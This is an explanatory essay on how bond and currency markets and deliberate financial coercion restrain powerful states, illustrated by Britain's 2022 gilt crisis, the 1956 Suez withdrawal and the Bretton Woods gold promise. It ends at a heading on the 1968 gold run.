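# Financial and Market Discipline on Dominant States, and How AI Superiority Could Erode It

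## How do markets put pressure on a state?

Market discipline is the pressure on a government when many investors sell its bonds or currency, or charge it more to borrow. Investors can apply this pressure without winning an election, a lawsuit or a war. This makes it relevant to how a powerful state treats people who are not its citizens, whom elections and courts help least.

A dominant state can bomb foreigners, shut its market to their goods or cut their banks off from its own. These foreigners cannot vote its government out, and no higher court can enforce a judgment against it. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) points out that democracy at home does not solve this problem. Elections make a government responsive to its own voters, who may want things that come at foreigners' expense. Outsiders can therefore restrain the state only through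 something else it needs, and nearly every state needs other people's money.

### Bonds, yields and refinancing

A government that spends more than it raises in tax borrows the difference, mostly by selling bonds. A bond is a promise to pay fixed interest each year and to repay the original sum on a set date. The buyer can sell the bond to someone else before then at the market price. The largest government bond market is for Treasuries, the bonds, notes and bills of the United States government. It stood at $31.5 trillion in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Why the bond market is flexing its muscles* (2026).

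The yield is the yearly return that a buyer gets at the bond's current price. It is easiest to see on a perpetual bond, which pays interest for ever and which the government need never repay. (Britain issued bonds like this, called consols, from 1751 and redeemed the last of them in 2015.) For a perpetual bond:

yield = yearly payment ÷ price

A perpetual government bond that pays $4 a year yields 4% to someone who buys it for $100. If demand for the bond falls and its price drops to $80, the next buyer still collects $4 a year, which is a 5% yield on $80. So "yields rose" and "bond prices fell" mean the same thing.

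Most bonds do have an end date, and their yield also includes the gain or loss between the purchase price and the sum repaid at the end. ICAEW's *Chart of the week* (2022) followed one gilt (a British government bond) that pays £1.50 a year and repays £100 in 2047. On 20 September 2022 it cost £65.54 and yielded 3.63%. The annual interest was about 2.3% of that price, and the rest of the yield came from the difference between the price and the £100 repayment. A week later the gilt cost £51.88 and yielded 4.89%.

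A drop like that hurts whoever owns the bond. The government's interest payments on that bond stay fixed, but it has to pay more when it next borrows. If investors can get 5% on an old perpetual bond, nobody will give $100 for a new one that pays $4 a year, so the new one has to pay $5. Governments borrow constantly, both to cover new deficits and to refinance old debt, which they seldom pay off. Refinancing means selling new bonds to repay the ones that fall due.

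One extra percentage point of interest on a debt of $31.5 trillion comes to about $315 billion a year, but only once the government has refinanced all of the debt. If a fifth of it fell due each year and the total stayed the same, the extra interest would be $63 billion a year after one year, $126 billion after two, and $315 billion after five. So a government with long-dated debt could, as far as its own interest bill goes, withstand a bad month or even a bad year in the bond market. When governments retreat within weeks, the cause is usually something that acts faster than the interest bill. One possible cause is the higher cost of credit to everyone else. American mortgage rates, for instance, tend to follow the yield on ten-year Treasuries, as ABC News explains, so a rise in yields can affect voters well before it adds much to the government's interest bill.

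Investors can also demand more from a state when they have good alternatives to its bonds. In August 2026 a 30-year Treasury yielded 5.27%, against 5.81% for British bonds, 3.76% for German ones and a little over 4% for Japanese ones. For years Japanese bonds had paid close to nothing, and a pension fund that wanted income had few options outside the United States.

### Exchange rates, reserves and capital flight

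An exchange rate is the price of one currency in another. When investors pull their money out of a country, they sell its bonds and then sell the currency they receive, which pushes the exchange rate down. Imports then cost more in the home currency, and consumer prices rise. The central bank may raise interest rates to hold inflation down, which makes borrowing even more expensive. A government that has borrowed in a foreign currency is worse off still, because its tax revenue buys less of the currency it owes.

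A government can counter this by using its reserves of foreign currency and gold. For example, it can sell dollars to buy its own currency, which supports the price. This works only while the dollars last, and investors who can see the reserves shrinking have a reason to sell sooner. Gross reserves can also overstate how much a government has available. Britain's gross reserves were about $176 billion in October 2022, but its net reserves, after subtracting what the government owed in foreign currency, were under $78 billion, according to HM Treasury's *UK official holdings of international reserves* (2022). A government that has promised a fixed exchange rate must keep spending its reserves or break that promise, while one that lets its currency float can leave its reserves alone because it has no particular rate to defend.

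Capital flight is the rapid movement of money out of a country or its currency. Investors who sell a government's bonds need someone to buy them, so their exit lowers the price of the bonds, not the number outstanding. Flight therefore shows up mostly as higher yields and a weaker currency, and only in extreme cases as a government that cannot find a lender at a rate it can afford.

### Britain, September and October 2022

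All three channels (higher borrowing costs, a falling currency and money leaving the country) operated at once in Britain in the autumn of 2022. On 23 September the new government of Liz Truss announced large tax cuts on top of a costly scheme to hold down energy bills. It proposed to borrow the money and published no independent forecast of the effect on the public finances.

Borrowing became more expensive within hours. The ten-year gilt yield closed at 3.495% on 22 September, 3.827% on the 23rd and 4.282% on Monday the 26th, according to Investment Week's *Yields on ten year gilts steady after surge past 4.2%*. Yields on longer bonds rose further. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in a letter that the four-day rise in 30-year yields was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. The rise affected households almost immediately. By 29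 September lenders had withdrawn about 40% of the mortgage products on the market, and by 5 October a typical two-year fixed rate was above 6%.

The pound fell about 4% against the dollar on the day of the announcement and touched a record low near $1.03 on the 26th. This was unusual because yields were rising, and higher yields normally attract foreign money and lift a currency, as interactive investor's *Bond Watch* noted at the time. Commentators compared the joint fall of bonds and sterling to a confidence crisis in an emerging market.

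Overseas investors sold almost £29 billion of gilts in September and October 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Foreigners Offloaded UK Bonds at Record Pace After Budget Tumult* (2022). The previous record, from 2009, was about a third smaller.

The government gave way in stages. It dropped the abolition of the top rate of income tax on 3 October. On 14 October Truss dismissed the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, and abandoned a promise to cancel a rise in corporation tax. Three days later the new chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed almost everything that Parliament had not yet passed. *Chancellor Statement* (Hunt, 2022) put the combined reversals at around £32 billion a year and gave the reason that "markets are asking serious questions about our commitment to sound public finances". Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. *Markets are cheering Liz Truss’ resignation as the pound extends gains*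 (Cherry and Gledhill, 2022) reported that the pound rose more than 1% that day and the ten-year yield slipped to 3.83%. The yield had closed at almost exactly that level on the day of the tax cuts.

This was partly a case of investors judging a budget and a government giving way, but much of the selling had little to do with anyone's opinion of the tax cuts. British pension schemes had put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to hold more long-dated gilts than their own capital would buy. *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) gives a simple example. A scheme puts £30 into a fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth £120, exactly what the fund owes, and the £30 is gone. Before that point, the fund must find more capital or sell gilts to pay down its debt. Selling drives prices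 lower, which forces the next fund to sell.

To estimate the effect of forced selling, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in large and small amounts. The budget should have affected both groups alike, so a gap between their prices suggests forced selling. The gap was about 7% at the peak of the crisis, from which they estimate that LDI selling caused roughly half of the fall in gilt prices. Fiscal policy likely caused the other half. The estimate is rough, and they treat the 7% as a possible lower bound because forced sales may have lowered prices across the whole market. Even so, it implies that the rise in yields in late September 2022 overstates how harshly investors judged the government. Many of the sellers were pension funds short of cash, and some of the schemes behind them were better off on paper because higher yields also reduce the present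 value of the pensions they owe.

The other half also had more to do with expected interest rates than with fear that Britain would fail to pay. Tax cuts funded by borrowing at a time of high inflation were likely to bring higher interest rates, and long-term yields rise when investors expect higher rates. At the worst point, traders were betting that the Bank of England would raise its rate as high as 6.25%. By late November that figure had fallen to 4.7%, according to Bloomberg.

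A state's own central bank can also relieve much of this pressure. On 28 September the Bank of England announced that it would buy long-dated gilts, and 30-year yields fell by more than a full percentage point that day, before the government had withdrawn any of its measures. By 5 October the Bank had needed to buy only £3.7 billion. But it had set an end date of 14 October and meant to keep to it. Ten-year yields climbed again to a 14-year high during October, and the government made its main reversals on the day the purchases ended and the following Monday. A central bank willing to buy without limit could have held yields down for longer, at the risk of more inflation and a weaker pound. The pressure on Truss therefore depended on fragile pension funds, a central bank that declined to finance the government indefinitely, and a governing party that lost its nerve as mortgage costs rose.

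### Market discipline and financial coercion

Market discipline typically comes from investors who have no common purpose and make no demands, so the government under pressure has nobody to bargain with. Truss was in this position when investors sold gilts in 2022, a sale that no foreign government had planned. Financial coercion, by contrast, is pressure that another government applies deliberately by withholding credit, blocking a rescue or selling assets. It comes with a stated or implied demand, and the government applying it can lift it in exchange for compliance.

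Investors respond to whatever threatens the value of their holdings, which may not include the thing that is hurting outsiders. A government that coerces another state can choose what to demand, such as a troop withdrawal, but it has to bear the burden of applying the pressure, and the target may retaliate, which is not a risk for an individual investor who sells a bond.

Grant and Keohane draw a related distinction between accountability and other limits on power. They define accountability as some people having a recognized right to hold a power-wielder to a standard, to judge whether it has met that standard, and to impose a penalty if it has not. Force does not qualify, even when the side using it talks of "holding someone accountable". Economic bargaining does not necessarily qualify either. Nineteenth-century states that haggled over tariffs limited one another, but none had accepted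 an obligation for which it could be called to answer. An earlier draft, *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2004), uses the example of Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian president. They count his election defeat and his trial in The Hague as accountability, but NATO's war over Kosovo and the American pressure on Serbia to hand him over as coercion. Financial coercion belongs in the same category as that pressure. It is less clear whether ordinary market pressure counts as accountability, since bondholders rarely claim a right to judge anybody.

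The two kinds of pressure often occur together. A run on a currency creates a need for outside help, which gives leverage to any government that can grant or block that help. The United States gained this leverage over Britain during the Suez crisis of 1956. An official act can also set off private selling. If a large foreign government began to dump a country's bonds, other holders would have reason to sell before the price fell further, and the damage could far exceed what the first seller could do alone.

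Official criticism alone may be enough to set off market pressure on a state. In late September 2022 the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, publicly criticized the British tax cuts. The Conversation's *Why IMF comments on the UK economy spooked traders and investors* says this rare rebuke made investors leave the gilt market faster. The IMF withheld nothing from Britain, so this was not coercion. The effect of its statement is also hard to isolate, because pension funds were already being forced to sell. But it is plausible that private sellers amplified the IMF's judgment.

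### Grant and Keohane's claim about powerful states

Grant and Keohane asked what can limit abuses of power in a world without a global electorate and found seven mechanisms already in operation.

| Mechanism | Who applies it | The penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organization | A damaged career |
| Supervisory | States, over bodies such as the World Bank | Less freedom to act, loss of office |
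| Fiscal | Funders | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | Limits on authority, up to criminal punishment |
| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers | Capital that costs more or is unavailable |
| Peer | Comparable organizations | Loss of cooperation and support |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Loss of prestige |

Market accountability is the kind of accountability that concerns lenders. Grant and Keohane insist that it is accountability to particular people, investors and consumers, who exert their influence wholly or partly through markets, and not to an abstract force called "the market". Investors who dislike a country's policies may stop investing there, or may demand a higher interest rate to keep investing. Consumers may refuse to buy from a company known for treating workers badly, or from one whose goods are poor or expensive. Both firms and governments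 can be held accountable this way. Information must be widely available, because investors cannot penalize a policy or a deficit that they do not know about.

They group market accountability with the mechanisms that rest on participation, in which the people affected by a decision do the judging. Supervisory, fiscal and legal accountability rest mostly on delegation, in which the judges are those who handed over the power, or a court applying rules. Markets therefore appeal to outsiders, because a foreigner can own a Treasury bond without ever having delegated power to the American president.

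However, the only governments in their example of market accountability are those of developing countries, which capital markets refused to finance during world financial crises. They sort states by strength. Weak states that live on aid answer to their funders and supervisors, while democracies of middling power have to compromise because they need the cooperation of others. Great powers such as the United States, they write, "do not depend on subventions from others or on markets". They treat the World Trade Organization as a partial exception, but international law is otherwise too weak to restrain great powers. That leaves peer and reputational accountability as the restraints from outside.

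Denying the legitimacy of a dominant state's actions and imposing sanctions on it both look like weak restraints. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that the war was legitimate, but the invasion went ahead. A state with ample resources, a large army and a public that does not mind foreign criticism may be largely immune from sanctions. If markets also fail to restrain such a state, the people it harms have very little recourse.

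In Grant and Keohane's 2004 draft, peer and reputational accountability are the only external forms of accountability to which powerful states are subject. In the published 2005 article, they are the only forms to which such states are "consistently subject, across a range of issue areas". The sentence about not depending on markets is the same in both. The later wording allows for occasional episodes in which investors restrain a great power, so a single example would not refute it, but a pattern of them would.

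They offer no evidence about debt for the claim, and taken literally it is wrong about the United States, which has $31.5 trillion of securities in the market and must keep finding buyers for more. A more charitable reading is that a great power borrows heavily, but on terms its lenders cannot easily worsen because they have nowhere better to put their money. That reading can be tested against past crises in which a powerful borrower did something its lenders disliked.

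## How did financial pressure force Britain out of Suez in 1956?

In 1956 Britain had bases and client governments across the Middle East, a veto at the United Nations and a currency that financed half of the world's trade. Yet five weeks after attacking Egypt, it agreed to leave without having recovered the Suez Canal, in large part because it was short of dollars. Britain stopped fighting on 6 November and on 3 December promised to withdraw its troops. Financial pressure explains the promise to withdraw much better than it explains the ceasefire, though accounts of the crisis often treat the two decisions as one.

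### From nationalisation to invasion

On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the canal. He wanted its revenue for a dam at Aswan, which Western governments had declined to finance. British and French shareholders owned most of the company, and the canal was a main route for Western Europe's oil.

Britain first tried financial coercion itself. By the next morning the Bank of England and the Treasury had frozen the Egyptian government's sterling accounts and barred residents of Egypt from dealing in pounds, but Nasser did not give way. Breuss-Burgess recounts in *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You* that Egypt even drew money from the IMF in September, and that IMF officials agreed to tell any journalist who asked that the transaction was routine.

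Britain and France then secretly agreed with Israel on 24 October that Israel would attack Egypt and they would step in as supposed peacekeepers. Israel invaded the Sinai peninsula on 29 October. The next day Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, gave both sides twelve hours to pull back ten miles from the canal. Lucas points out in *Divided We Stand* that the main Israeli force was still 50 to 100 miles short of the canal, so Israel could have advanced at least another 40 miles and still complied. The bombing of Egypt began on 31 October. Paratroops landed on 5 November, and the main force came ashore the next day.

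According to *Suez and Britain's Decline as a World Power* (Peden, 2012), the Treasury knew before the crisis began that sterling was weak. But the chancellor, Harold Macmillan, believed that Britain could not survive as a global power without beating Nasser, and he expected American help with the pound. In late September he sounded out George Humphrey, the American Treasury secretary. According to *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001), Humphrey promised nothing, but Macmillan went home confident anyway. On 30 October the cabinet considered delaying the bombing for a day to seek American support. Macmillan now admitted that a long war might require American money. Ministers agreed that they should not alienate the United States "more than was absolutely necessary", but went ahead.

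President Eisenhower was furious. He told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that he saw no reason to find dollars for allies who "put us in a hole and expect us to rescue them", but Dulles had argued that morning that the United States could not let Britain go under economically. When the bombing started, American reconnaissance crews were still sharing photographs of the damage with the British. The American government therefore does not seem to have planned the financial pressure of the following weeks in advance.

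### Why a country with a trade surplus faced a run

Under Bretton Woods, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, Britain had promised to keep the pound between $2.78 and $2.82. This range surrounded the official rate, or parity, of $2.80, which Britain had chosen when it devalued in 1949. When the pound fell to the lower limit, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with dollars from Britain's reserves.

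Britain ran a surplus on its current account, which covers trade and income from abroad, throughout 1956 and 1957. The surplus would ordinarily have added to Britain's reserves, but banks, companies and governments around the world could still sell pounds they had accumulated earlier. British controls on moving money abroad were too porous to stop them.

Traders could also hurry or delay payments, a practice known as leads and lags. A British importer who owed dollars for next month's cotton had reason to buy them immediately, in case they cost more later. An American who owed pounds had reason to wait. Neither choice changed the amount of trade, but both drained the reserves because the Bank had to supply dollars earlier and received them later.

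The fixed exchange rate made selling pounds what Boughton calls a one-way bet, because the possible loss was small compared with the possible gain. Suppose, ignoring interest and fees, that a trader sold £1 million at $2.78 and received $2.78 million. If Britain then devalued to $2.50, the trader could buy back £1,112,000, for a profit of £112,000. If the parity held, the worst outcome was buying the pounds back at $2.82, for a loss of about £14,000.

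Since the late 1940s the Bank of England had tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve. It assumed that traders would take a lower figure as a sign that Britain was seriously considering devaluing the pound or letting it float. Britain could still pay for its imports with slightly less than $2 billion, but if enough holders of pounds took the threshold seriously, each would want to sell before the others did.

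Traders doubted the pound's parity before the invasion, and Suez turned a chronic weakness into a run. In *Suez and Sterling, 1956* (1999), Klug and Smith studied daily exchange rates and reserves and found that the Bank's support for the pound at its lower limit had lost credibility as early as July. Such doubts can appear in forward rates, the prices that traders agree today for currency they will exchange later. A forward price below $2.78 means that traders are not counting on the limit to hold. Klug and Smith also found that the Bank reacted to the price of "transferable" sterling, foreign-owned pounds that changed hands in New York outside the official London market. In *The Bank on the Market*, Naef (2022) takes this as a sign that the Bank cared about the pound's price abroad as well as at home. Naef's record of the Bank's dealings shows that it steadily sold dollars from 1954 to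 1957, and that its heaviest month of sales between 1952 and 1958 was November 1956.

### What Britain lost, and what Macmillan told the cabinet

Hansard (1956), the official report of Parliament's debates, records the figures Macmillan gave on 4 December. He stated the changes and the final level, from which the earlier levels can be calculated.

| Period in 1956 | Change in gold and dollar reserves | Level at the end |
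|---|---|---|
| January to June | +$265 million | $2,385 million |
| July to September | −$57 million | $2,328 million |
| October | −$84 million | $2,244 million |
| November | −$279 million | $1,965 million |

The summer figure understates the drain on Britain's reserves because it includes a single large payment from the sale of the Trinidad Oil Company. Without that payment, the reserves would have fallen by about $230 million between July and September and stood near $2,070 million at the end of October. Losses in the first week of November would then have taken them below the floor.

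Britain's gold and dollar reserves fell by $279 million during November 1956, according to the official table in Hansard's *Gold and Dollar Position* (1956). *A War on Two Fronts* (eoinaldo) mistakenly places that whole loss in "the first few days of November" and the summer's $57 million loss in September alone. Some of the November fall was not speculation. It included $28 million that Britain owed to the European Payments Union, a clearing system for trade within Western Europe, and payments for oil contracts that Macmillan had authorised. Macmillan told Parliament that he could not say exactly how much of the rest came from leads and lags and how much from people fleeing the pound.

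The cabinet met on the morning of 6 November and decided to stop fighting. According to Macmillan's memoirs and his authorised biographer, Alistair Horne, he told his colleagues that the reserves had fallen by £100 million ($280 million at $2.80 to the pound) in the past week, an eighth of what remained. But the historian Diane Kunz (1990) found that the week's loss was $85 million, a figure Macmillan received on 7 November. The month's losses did not reach $200 million until the 16th.

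Kunz concludes that Macmillan knowingly misled the cabinet. She rejects the idea that he confused dollars with pounds, because he was shrewd and would have checked such a figure. He also had little to fear from his colleagues. Only Eden and R. A. Butler, a former chancellor, could have challenged him. Eden was ill, and Butler had never liked the war.

Her correction of the figure is convincing, but her charge that Macmillan lied is less well supported. Her evidence for what he said comes from memoirs and biographies published years later. The £100 million in those books is also almost exactly the loss for all of November, which nobody could have known on the 6th. Someone recalling the events may have assigned the month's loss to the decisive week, much as *A War on Two Fronts* does. Historians who reject the charge of lying still argue that Macmillan failed to pass on the Treasury's warnings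 that autumn and gave specious reasons for changing his mind.

According to Kunz, Macmillan was also wrong to say that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had joined in dumping sterling. The American government's sterling holdings fell by only £4 million between the end of September and the end of December, to £26 million. Documents first mention heavy selling in New York on 20 and 21 November, but the location doesn't show who the sellers were. Macmillan was right that the United States would not let Britain borrow from the IMF until it accepted a ceasefire.

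### Why Britain stopped fighting

If Macmillan did give the false figure, then part of the financial pressure ministers felt on 6 November was imaginary. The reserves still stood at about $2,160 million, comfortably above the floor. But ministers had good reason to fear the next few weeks, because the losses had accelerated and the United States was blocking the obvious source of help. Eden later wrote that the run on the pound was a worse danger than the threats from Moscow. His testimony carries weight, though a prime minister explaining a defeat might well prefer to blame a run on the currency rather than a failure of judgment.

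Britain faced several other pressures that week. On 2 November the United Nations General Assembly voted overwhelmingly for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. The vote cannot have been enough by itself, because the landings went ahead afterwards, but it left Britain isolated, and the accompanying plan offered a UN force to which Britain could hand over. Britain's pretext was also weakening, because it claimed to be separating Egyptian and Israeli troops who had largely stopped fighting each other by 6 November.

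On 5 November, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent Eden a letter that hinted at rocket attacks, and also wrote to Eisenhower. The American government took the threat seriously, issuing a public statement that day and completing two special intelligence estimates on the 6th, according to the State Department's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention*. But the Soviet army was busy crushing an uprising in Hungary, and Eden's own ranking of the dangers suggests the letter was not decisive. It may have mattered more by making the Americans more impatient for the war to end.

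By 6 November, Britain had felt almost none of the effects of the oil disruption. With the canal and the pipeline from Iraq out of action, it would have to replace Middle Eastern oil with oil bought in dollars. That would cause shortages at home and drain the reserves further, so oil and money are hard to separate as explanations. By early December, the government was preparing to ration petrol and had raised the duty by a shilling a gallon.

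The government also faced resignations. Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister, had decided to resign on 31 October, and Lord Mountbatten, the head of the navy, had offered to. Lucas describes friendly governments that were also in trouble. Iraq's prime minister doubted his government could survive more than a week unless Britain acted against Israel, and Pakistan's government faced public calls to leave the Commonwealth. In the British cabinet, Butler had disliked the war from the start, and Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, had raised the idea of delaying the bombing. Macmillan's reversal mattered more than their doubts because he had been one of the war's strongest supporters.

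Britain faced so many pressures at once that the evidence does not show that any single one caused the ceasefire. Britain might well have stopped on 6 November, or within days of it, even if the pound had been steady. American opposition, which included the refusal of money, was behind much of this pressure, at the United Nations as well as at the IMF.

### Why Britain agreed to leave

In accepting the ceasefire, the cabinet did not think it had agreed to withdraw. Macmillan expected the ceasefire to satisfy the Americans and give British and French troops cover to stay in Egypt. But the American government insisted on the whole UN resolution, including the withdrawal, and continued to refuse support.

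The run that Macmillan had described early in the month now took place. By 16 November the reserves were down to about $2,044 million, and within the next two weeks they fell below the floor. British terms softened over the same period. On 17 November Winthrop Aldrich reported to Washington, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1956), that Britain might begin withdrawing as UN troops arrived, provided those troops protected the canal and its future operation was settled satisfactorily. Two days later Macmillan said privately that the month's payments figures would be "very bad" and that he faced a very difficult choice, according to the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956).

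On 22 November Macmillan appealed directly to Humphrey. In his telegram, which appears in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*, he blamed the losses on Britain's position as "the major banker for the world" and warned that an economic disaster would be a victory for the communists. He also mentioned that American officials received Britain's reserve figures every week; the public saw them once a month. Humphrey therefore had a clearer view than most people selling pounds of how little time Macmillan had left.

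Humphrey replied that the United States would help when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". He warned that even then Britain should not expect to draw more than $561 million from the IMF, the most it could take without a special arrangement, because a larger sum might cause a run on the IMF.

Britain then had to decide by 4 December, when the November reserve figure was due to be published and would show that its reserves were below $2 billion. Macmillan needed to announce a rescue at the same time. By 27 November, Lloyd had taken definite withdrawal proposals to Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, and had hoped to announce them on the 29th. He postponed the statement to consult the French and his colleagues in London, according to the National Library of Sweden's *Aide Memoire*. Eden, whose health had broken down, was by then resting in Jamaica, and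 Butler presided over the cabinet. At one meeting, ministers discussed the economic situation, a rise in oil prices and the final draft of an Anglo-French declaration on the canal, according to a summary by CVCE (2014), a digital archive of European history.

On 3 December the government announced its withdrawal and set 22 December as the deadline for the last troops to leave. Macmillan's representatives saw Humphrey the same day to learn what support Britain would get in return. He repeated that he could not support a large IMF operation, but then astonished them by proposing that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange a stand-by credit, a sum available on request, for another $739 million. Together these came to $1.3 billion, the whole of Britain's IMF quota. One British participant recalled that Humphrey wanted to convince the world that the pound had enough backing to survive any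 attack.

Macmillan told Parliament the next day that an American agency would also lend promptly against Britain's holdings of dollar securities if asked. The United States Treasury would recommend that Congress change the terms of a post-war loan on which Britain was seeking relief from about $82 million in interest. The IMF's board approved the credits on 10 December (Hansard, 1956), with only Egypt abstaining. IMF rules prohibited lending to finance a large and sustained outflow of capital, which Britain was suffering. With American support, the board approved the credits anyway, citing the danger to the international financial system.

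The case for money as the decisive cause is much stronger for the withdrawal than for the ceasefire, because most of the other possible causes had changed little or had weakened. The UN had been demanding withdrawal since 2 November, and the Soviet threat had receded. Oil was getting scarcer, but over weeks and months. Meanwhile, the reserves had fallen by more than a tenth, the date for publishing the figures was approaching, and the one government that could arrange a rescue had made withdrawal its condition. Breuss-Burgess argues that historians have treated bodies such as the UN and the IMF too much as instruments of states, and this is partly right. UN troops made it easier for Britain to leave without appearing to abandon the canal to Nasser, and the UN resolution let Humphrey present his demand as the world's. But Britain had been able to defy that resolution for a month, while doing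 so did not yet threaten sterling's parity.

### France and Israel

France took part in the same invasion and faced the same UN votes and Soviet threats, but it did not have Britain's currency problem. The French franc was not convertible, so foreigners had not built up large holdings that they could sell for dollars. Boughton writes that speculative pressure was unimportant for France, Israel and Egypt. France did use the IMF, as all four combatants did, but for conventional balance-of-payments support.

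By putting pressure on the pound, the American government could get both British and French troops to withdraw. France felt the pressure less directly but left at the same time as Britain, probably because it could not easily continue their joint operation alone. Egypt's foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, did not ask Hammarskjöld about the French position in late November because he assumed France would follow Britain, according to a note in the National Library of Sweden (1956).

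Israel was less tied to the British decision and kept troops in Egypt until March 1957. This fits the view that a run on the pound hurried Britain out, but it is weak evidence because Israel shared a border with Egypt and had security reasons for staying that Britain lacked.

### Could Britain have floated the pound and stayed?

Floating the pound would have stopped the drain on reserves, because the Bank would no longer have had a rate to defend. Macmillan expected Britain's current account to be roughly in balance over the year to June 1957, even with the canal closed, so Britain did not depend on foreign credit that would be withdrawn if it gave up the fixed rate. In accounting terms, it could have let the pound fall and kept an army in Egypt.

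If Britain had floated the pound and it had fallen by 10%, every dollar of imports would have cost 11% more in pounds, just as Britain was replacing Middle Eastern oil with oil priced in dollars. The damage to the sterling area would have been worse. The members of this group, mostly Commonwealth countries, held their reserves in pounds and traded on preferential terms, and a float would have cut the dollar value of those reserves without their consent. The British government had already failed to consult the Commonwealth about the war, and India bitterly opposed the war. Some of these countries might have moved their money elsewhere, and Britain would have lost a large part of the international standing that it had gone to Suez to protect.

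No important faction in London wanted to take that risk. When Macmillan announced the losses, Harold Wilson replied for the opposition that sterling's strength was a national asset and promised to support measures to protect it. Britain could also have stopped foreigners from spending their pounds, as it had done to Egypt in July, but sterling would soon have ceased to be a reserve currency.

Floating the pound would not have removed the other pressures either. Britain would still have needed oil from the Western Hemisphere and would still have been defying the UN and the United States, its main ally. The pound was floating in 2022, yet investors' sales of government bonds still helped push the Truss government into retreat. Britain could therefore probably have floated the pound and stayed at the canal for a while. Ministers gave up the canal because they valued the pound's fixed exchange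 rate more, so Britain was "forced" out only in the sense that staying would have meant sacrificing too much.

They seem to have understood this. Macmillan told the cabinet on 8 January 1957 that "Suez hasn't changed situation – but it has revealed it", in the shorthand of The National Archives' *Cabinet Minutes* (1957). At a second meeting that day, the Lord President warned that adopting any new defence policy without first agreeing it with the Americans would repeat "the cardinal error we made over Suez". Peden similarly concludes from the archives that the crisis merely confirmed Britain's existing dependence on the United States.

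### What made the pressure work

Because the pound's exchange rate was fixed, private sellers could bet on a devaluation at little cost, and the government had a specific rate to defend. A floating pound would have fallen too, but ministers could have argued about the size of the fall. Losing the fixed rate would be a visible failure, and ministers could expect it to come when the monthly reserve figures were published.

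Britain's reserves were also small compared with the outflows it could face. At the end of October they were only $244 million above the floor, and one month of heavy losses used that up. The government also owned between $750 million and $1 billion of dollar securities, enough to cover about three months of losses at November's pace. But most were industrial and commercial holdings that it did not want to sell, and the loan Macmillan hoped to raise against them would have come from an American agency.

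That left the United States in control of the rescue. It could refuse its own money, and it had enough influence to hold up the IMF's. It did not have to sell any sterling, because private holders were already doing so, and waiting did it little harm. (In the 1960s, with the dollar under strain, American officials would worry far more about what a falling pound might do to them.) The American demand in 1956 was simple for Britain to meet and easy for others to check. Because the United States could end the run as well as prolong it, compliance brought relief within a day.

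Britain had no such control over Egypt's access to money that summer. It froze the sterling accounts of Egypt, a much weaker country, but within two months Egypt was drawing dollars from the IMF.

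## Why does issuing the dollar shield the United States?

In 1956 Britain had to buy pounds from anyone selling them, using dollars, which it could not create. Until August 1971 the United States had a similar obligation to exchange dollars for gold, which gave foreign governments some hold over American policy. President Nixon ended that obligation, and since then the United States has owed the rest of the world mostly dollars, which its own central bank issues.

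### The promise to pay gold

Under Bretton Woods, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States Treasury promised to sell gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. The promise looked safe at first. The United States held about three-quarters of the world's official gold, according to Ghizoni's *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*. In 1950 an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told the Bank of England, "We still have $23 billion in gold bars", and said he saw no danger of losing enough to be frightened.

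The system already spared the United States most of what Britain went through. When Americans spent more in West Germany than Germans spent in America, German exporters exchanged the extra dollars for marks. The German central bank had to buy those dollars to stop the mark from rising above its fixed rate, and it could then lend them back to the United States by buying Treasuries. An American deficit therefore led foreign central banks to lend to the United States, whereas a British deficit drained reserves and pushed the government towards austerity. As Bordo, Monnet and Naef (2017) explain in *The Gold Pool (1961-1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods System*, the Federal Reserve also routinely offset the effect of dollar outflows on the American money supply, so the outflows did little to tighten credit at home.

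A foreign government that did not want to keep lending could ask for gold. By 1959 the American gold stock only just matched the dollars that foreigners held. By 1966 the dollars held by foreign governments and central banks alone exceeded it. Each central bank now had a reason to act before the others did, as holders of pounds had in 1956. The economist Robert Triffin had described this problem, now called the Triffin dilemma, in 1960. World trade was growing faster than the supply of gold, so other countries needed more dollars as reserves, but every additional dollar made the promise to pay gold less believable.

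American officials tried to keep foreigners from demanding gold for their dollars. They taxed capital outflows and sold allies bonds denominated in the allies' own currencies. From 1962 the Federal Reserve set up swap lines, agreements in which two central banks exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange at a rate fixed in advance. A foreign central bank that used one was protected if the dollar lost value, so it had less reason to ask for gold. The lines grew from $900 million in 1962 to $11.2 billion in 1971.

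The United States also used its army as leverage, threatening to withdraw troops from West Germany. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the West German government agreed to hold dollars instead of gold in return for a stronger American garrison. West Germany was one of the largest creditors of the United States, but it needed American protection too much to demand gold for its dollars.

French officials objected that the United States could pay for its deficits by issuing more of its own money, which no other country could do. In February 1965 President Charles de Gaulle proposed a return to the gold standard, and France converted large sums of dollars into gold that year. This was financial coercion, because France wanted to force the United States to reduce its deficits. It had little lasting success. The American payments deficit had already fallen from $3.9 billion in 1960 to $1.3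 billion in 1965, according to a statement by President Lyndon Johnson (The American Presidency Project). Time (1968) reported that it then rose to $3.6 billion in 1967, of which the Vietnam War accounted for $1.5 billion.

### The gold run of March 1968

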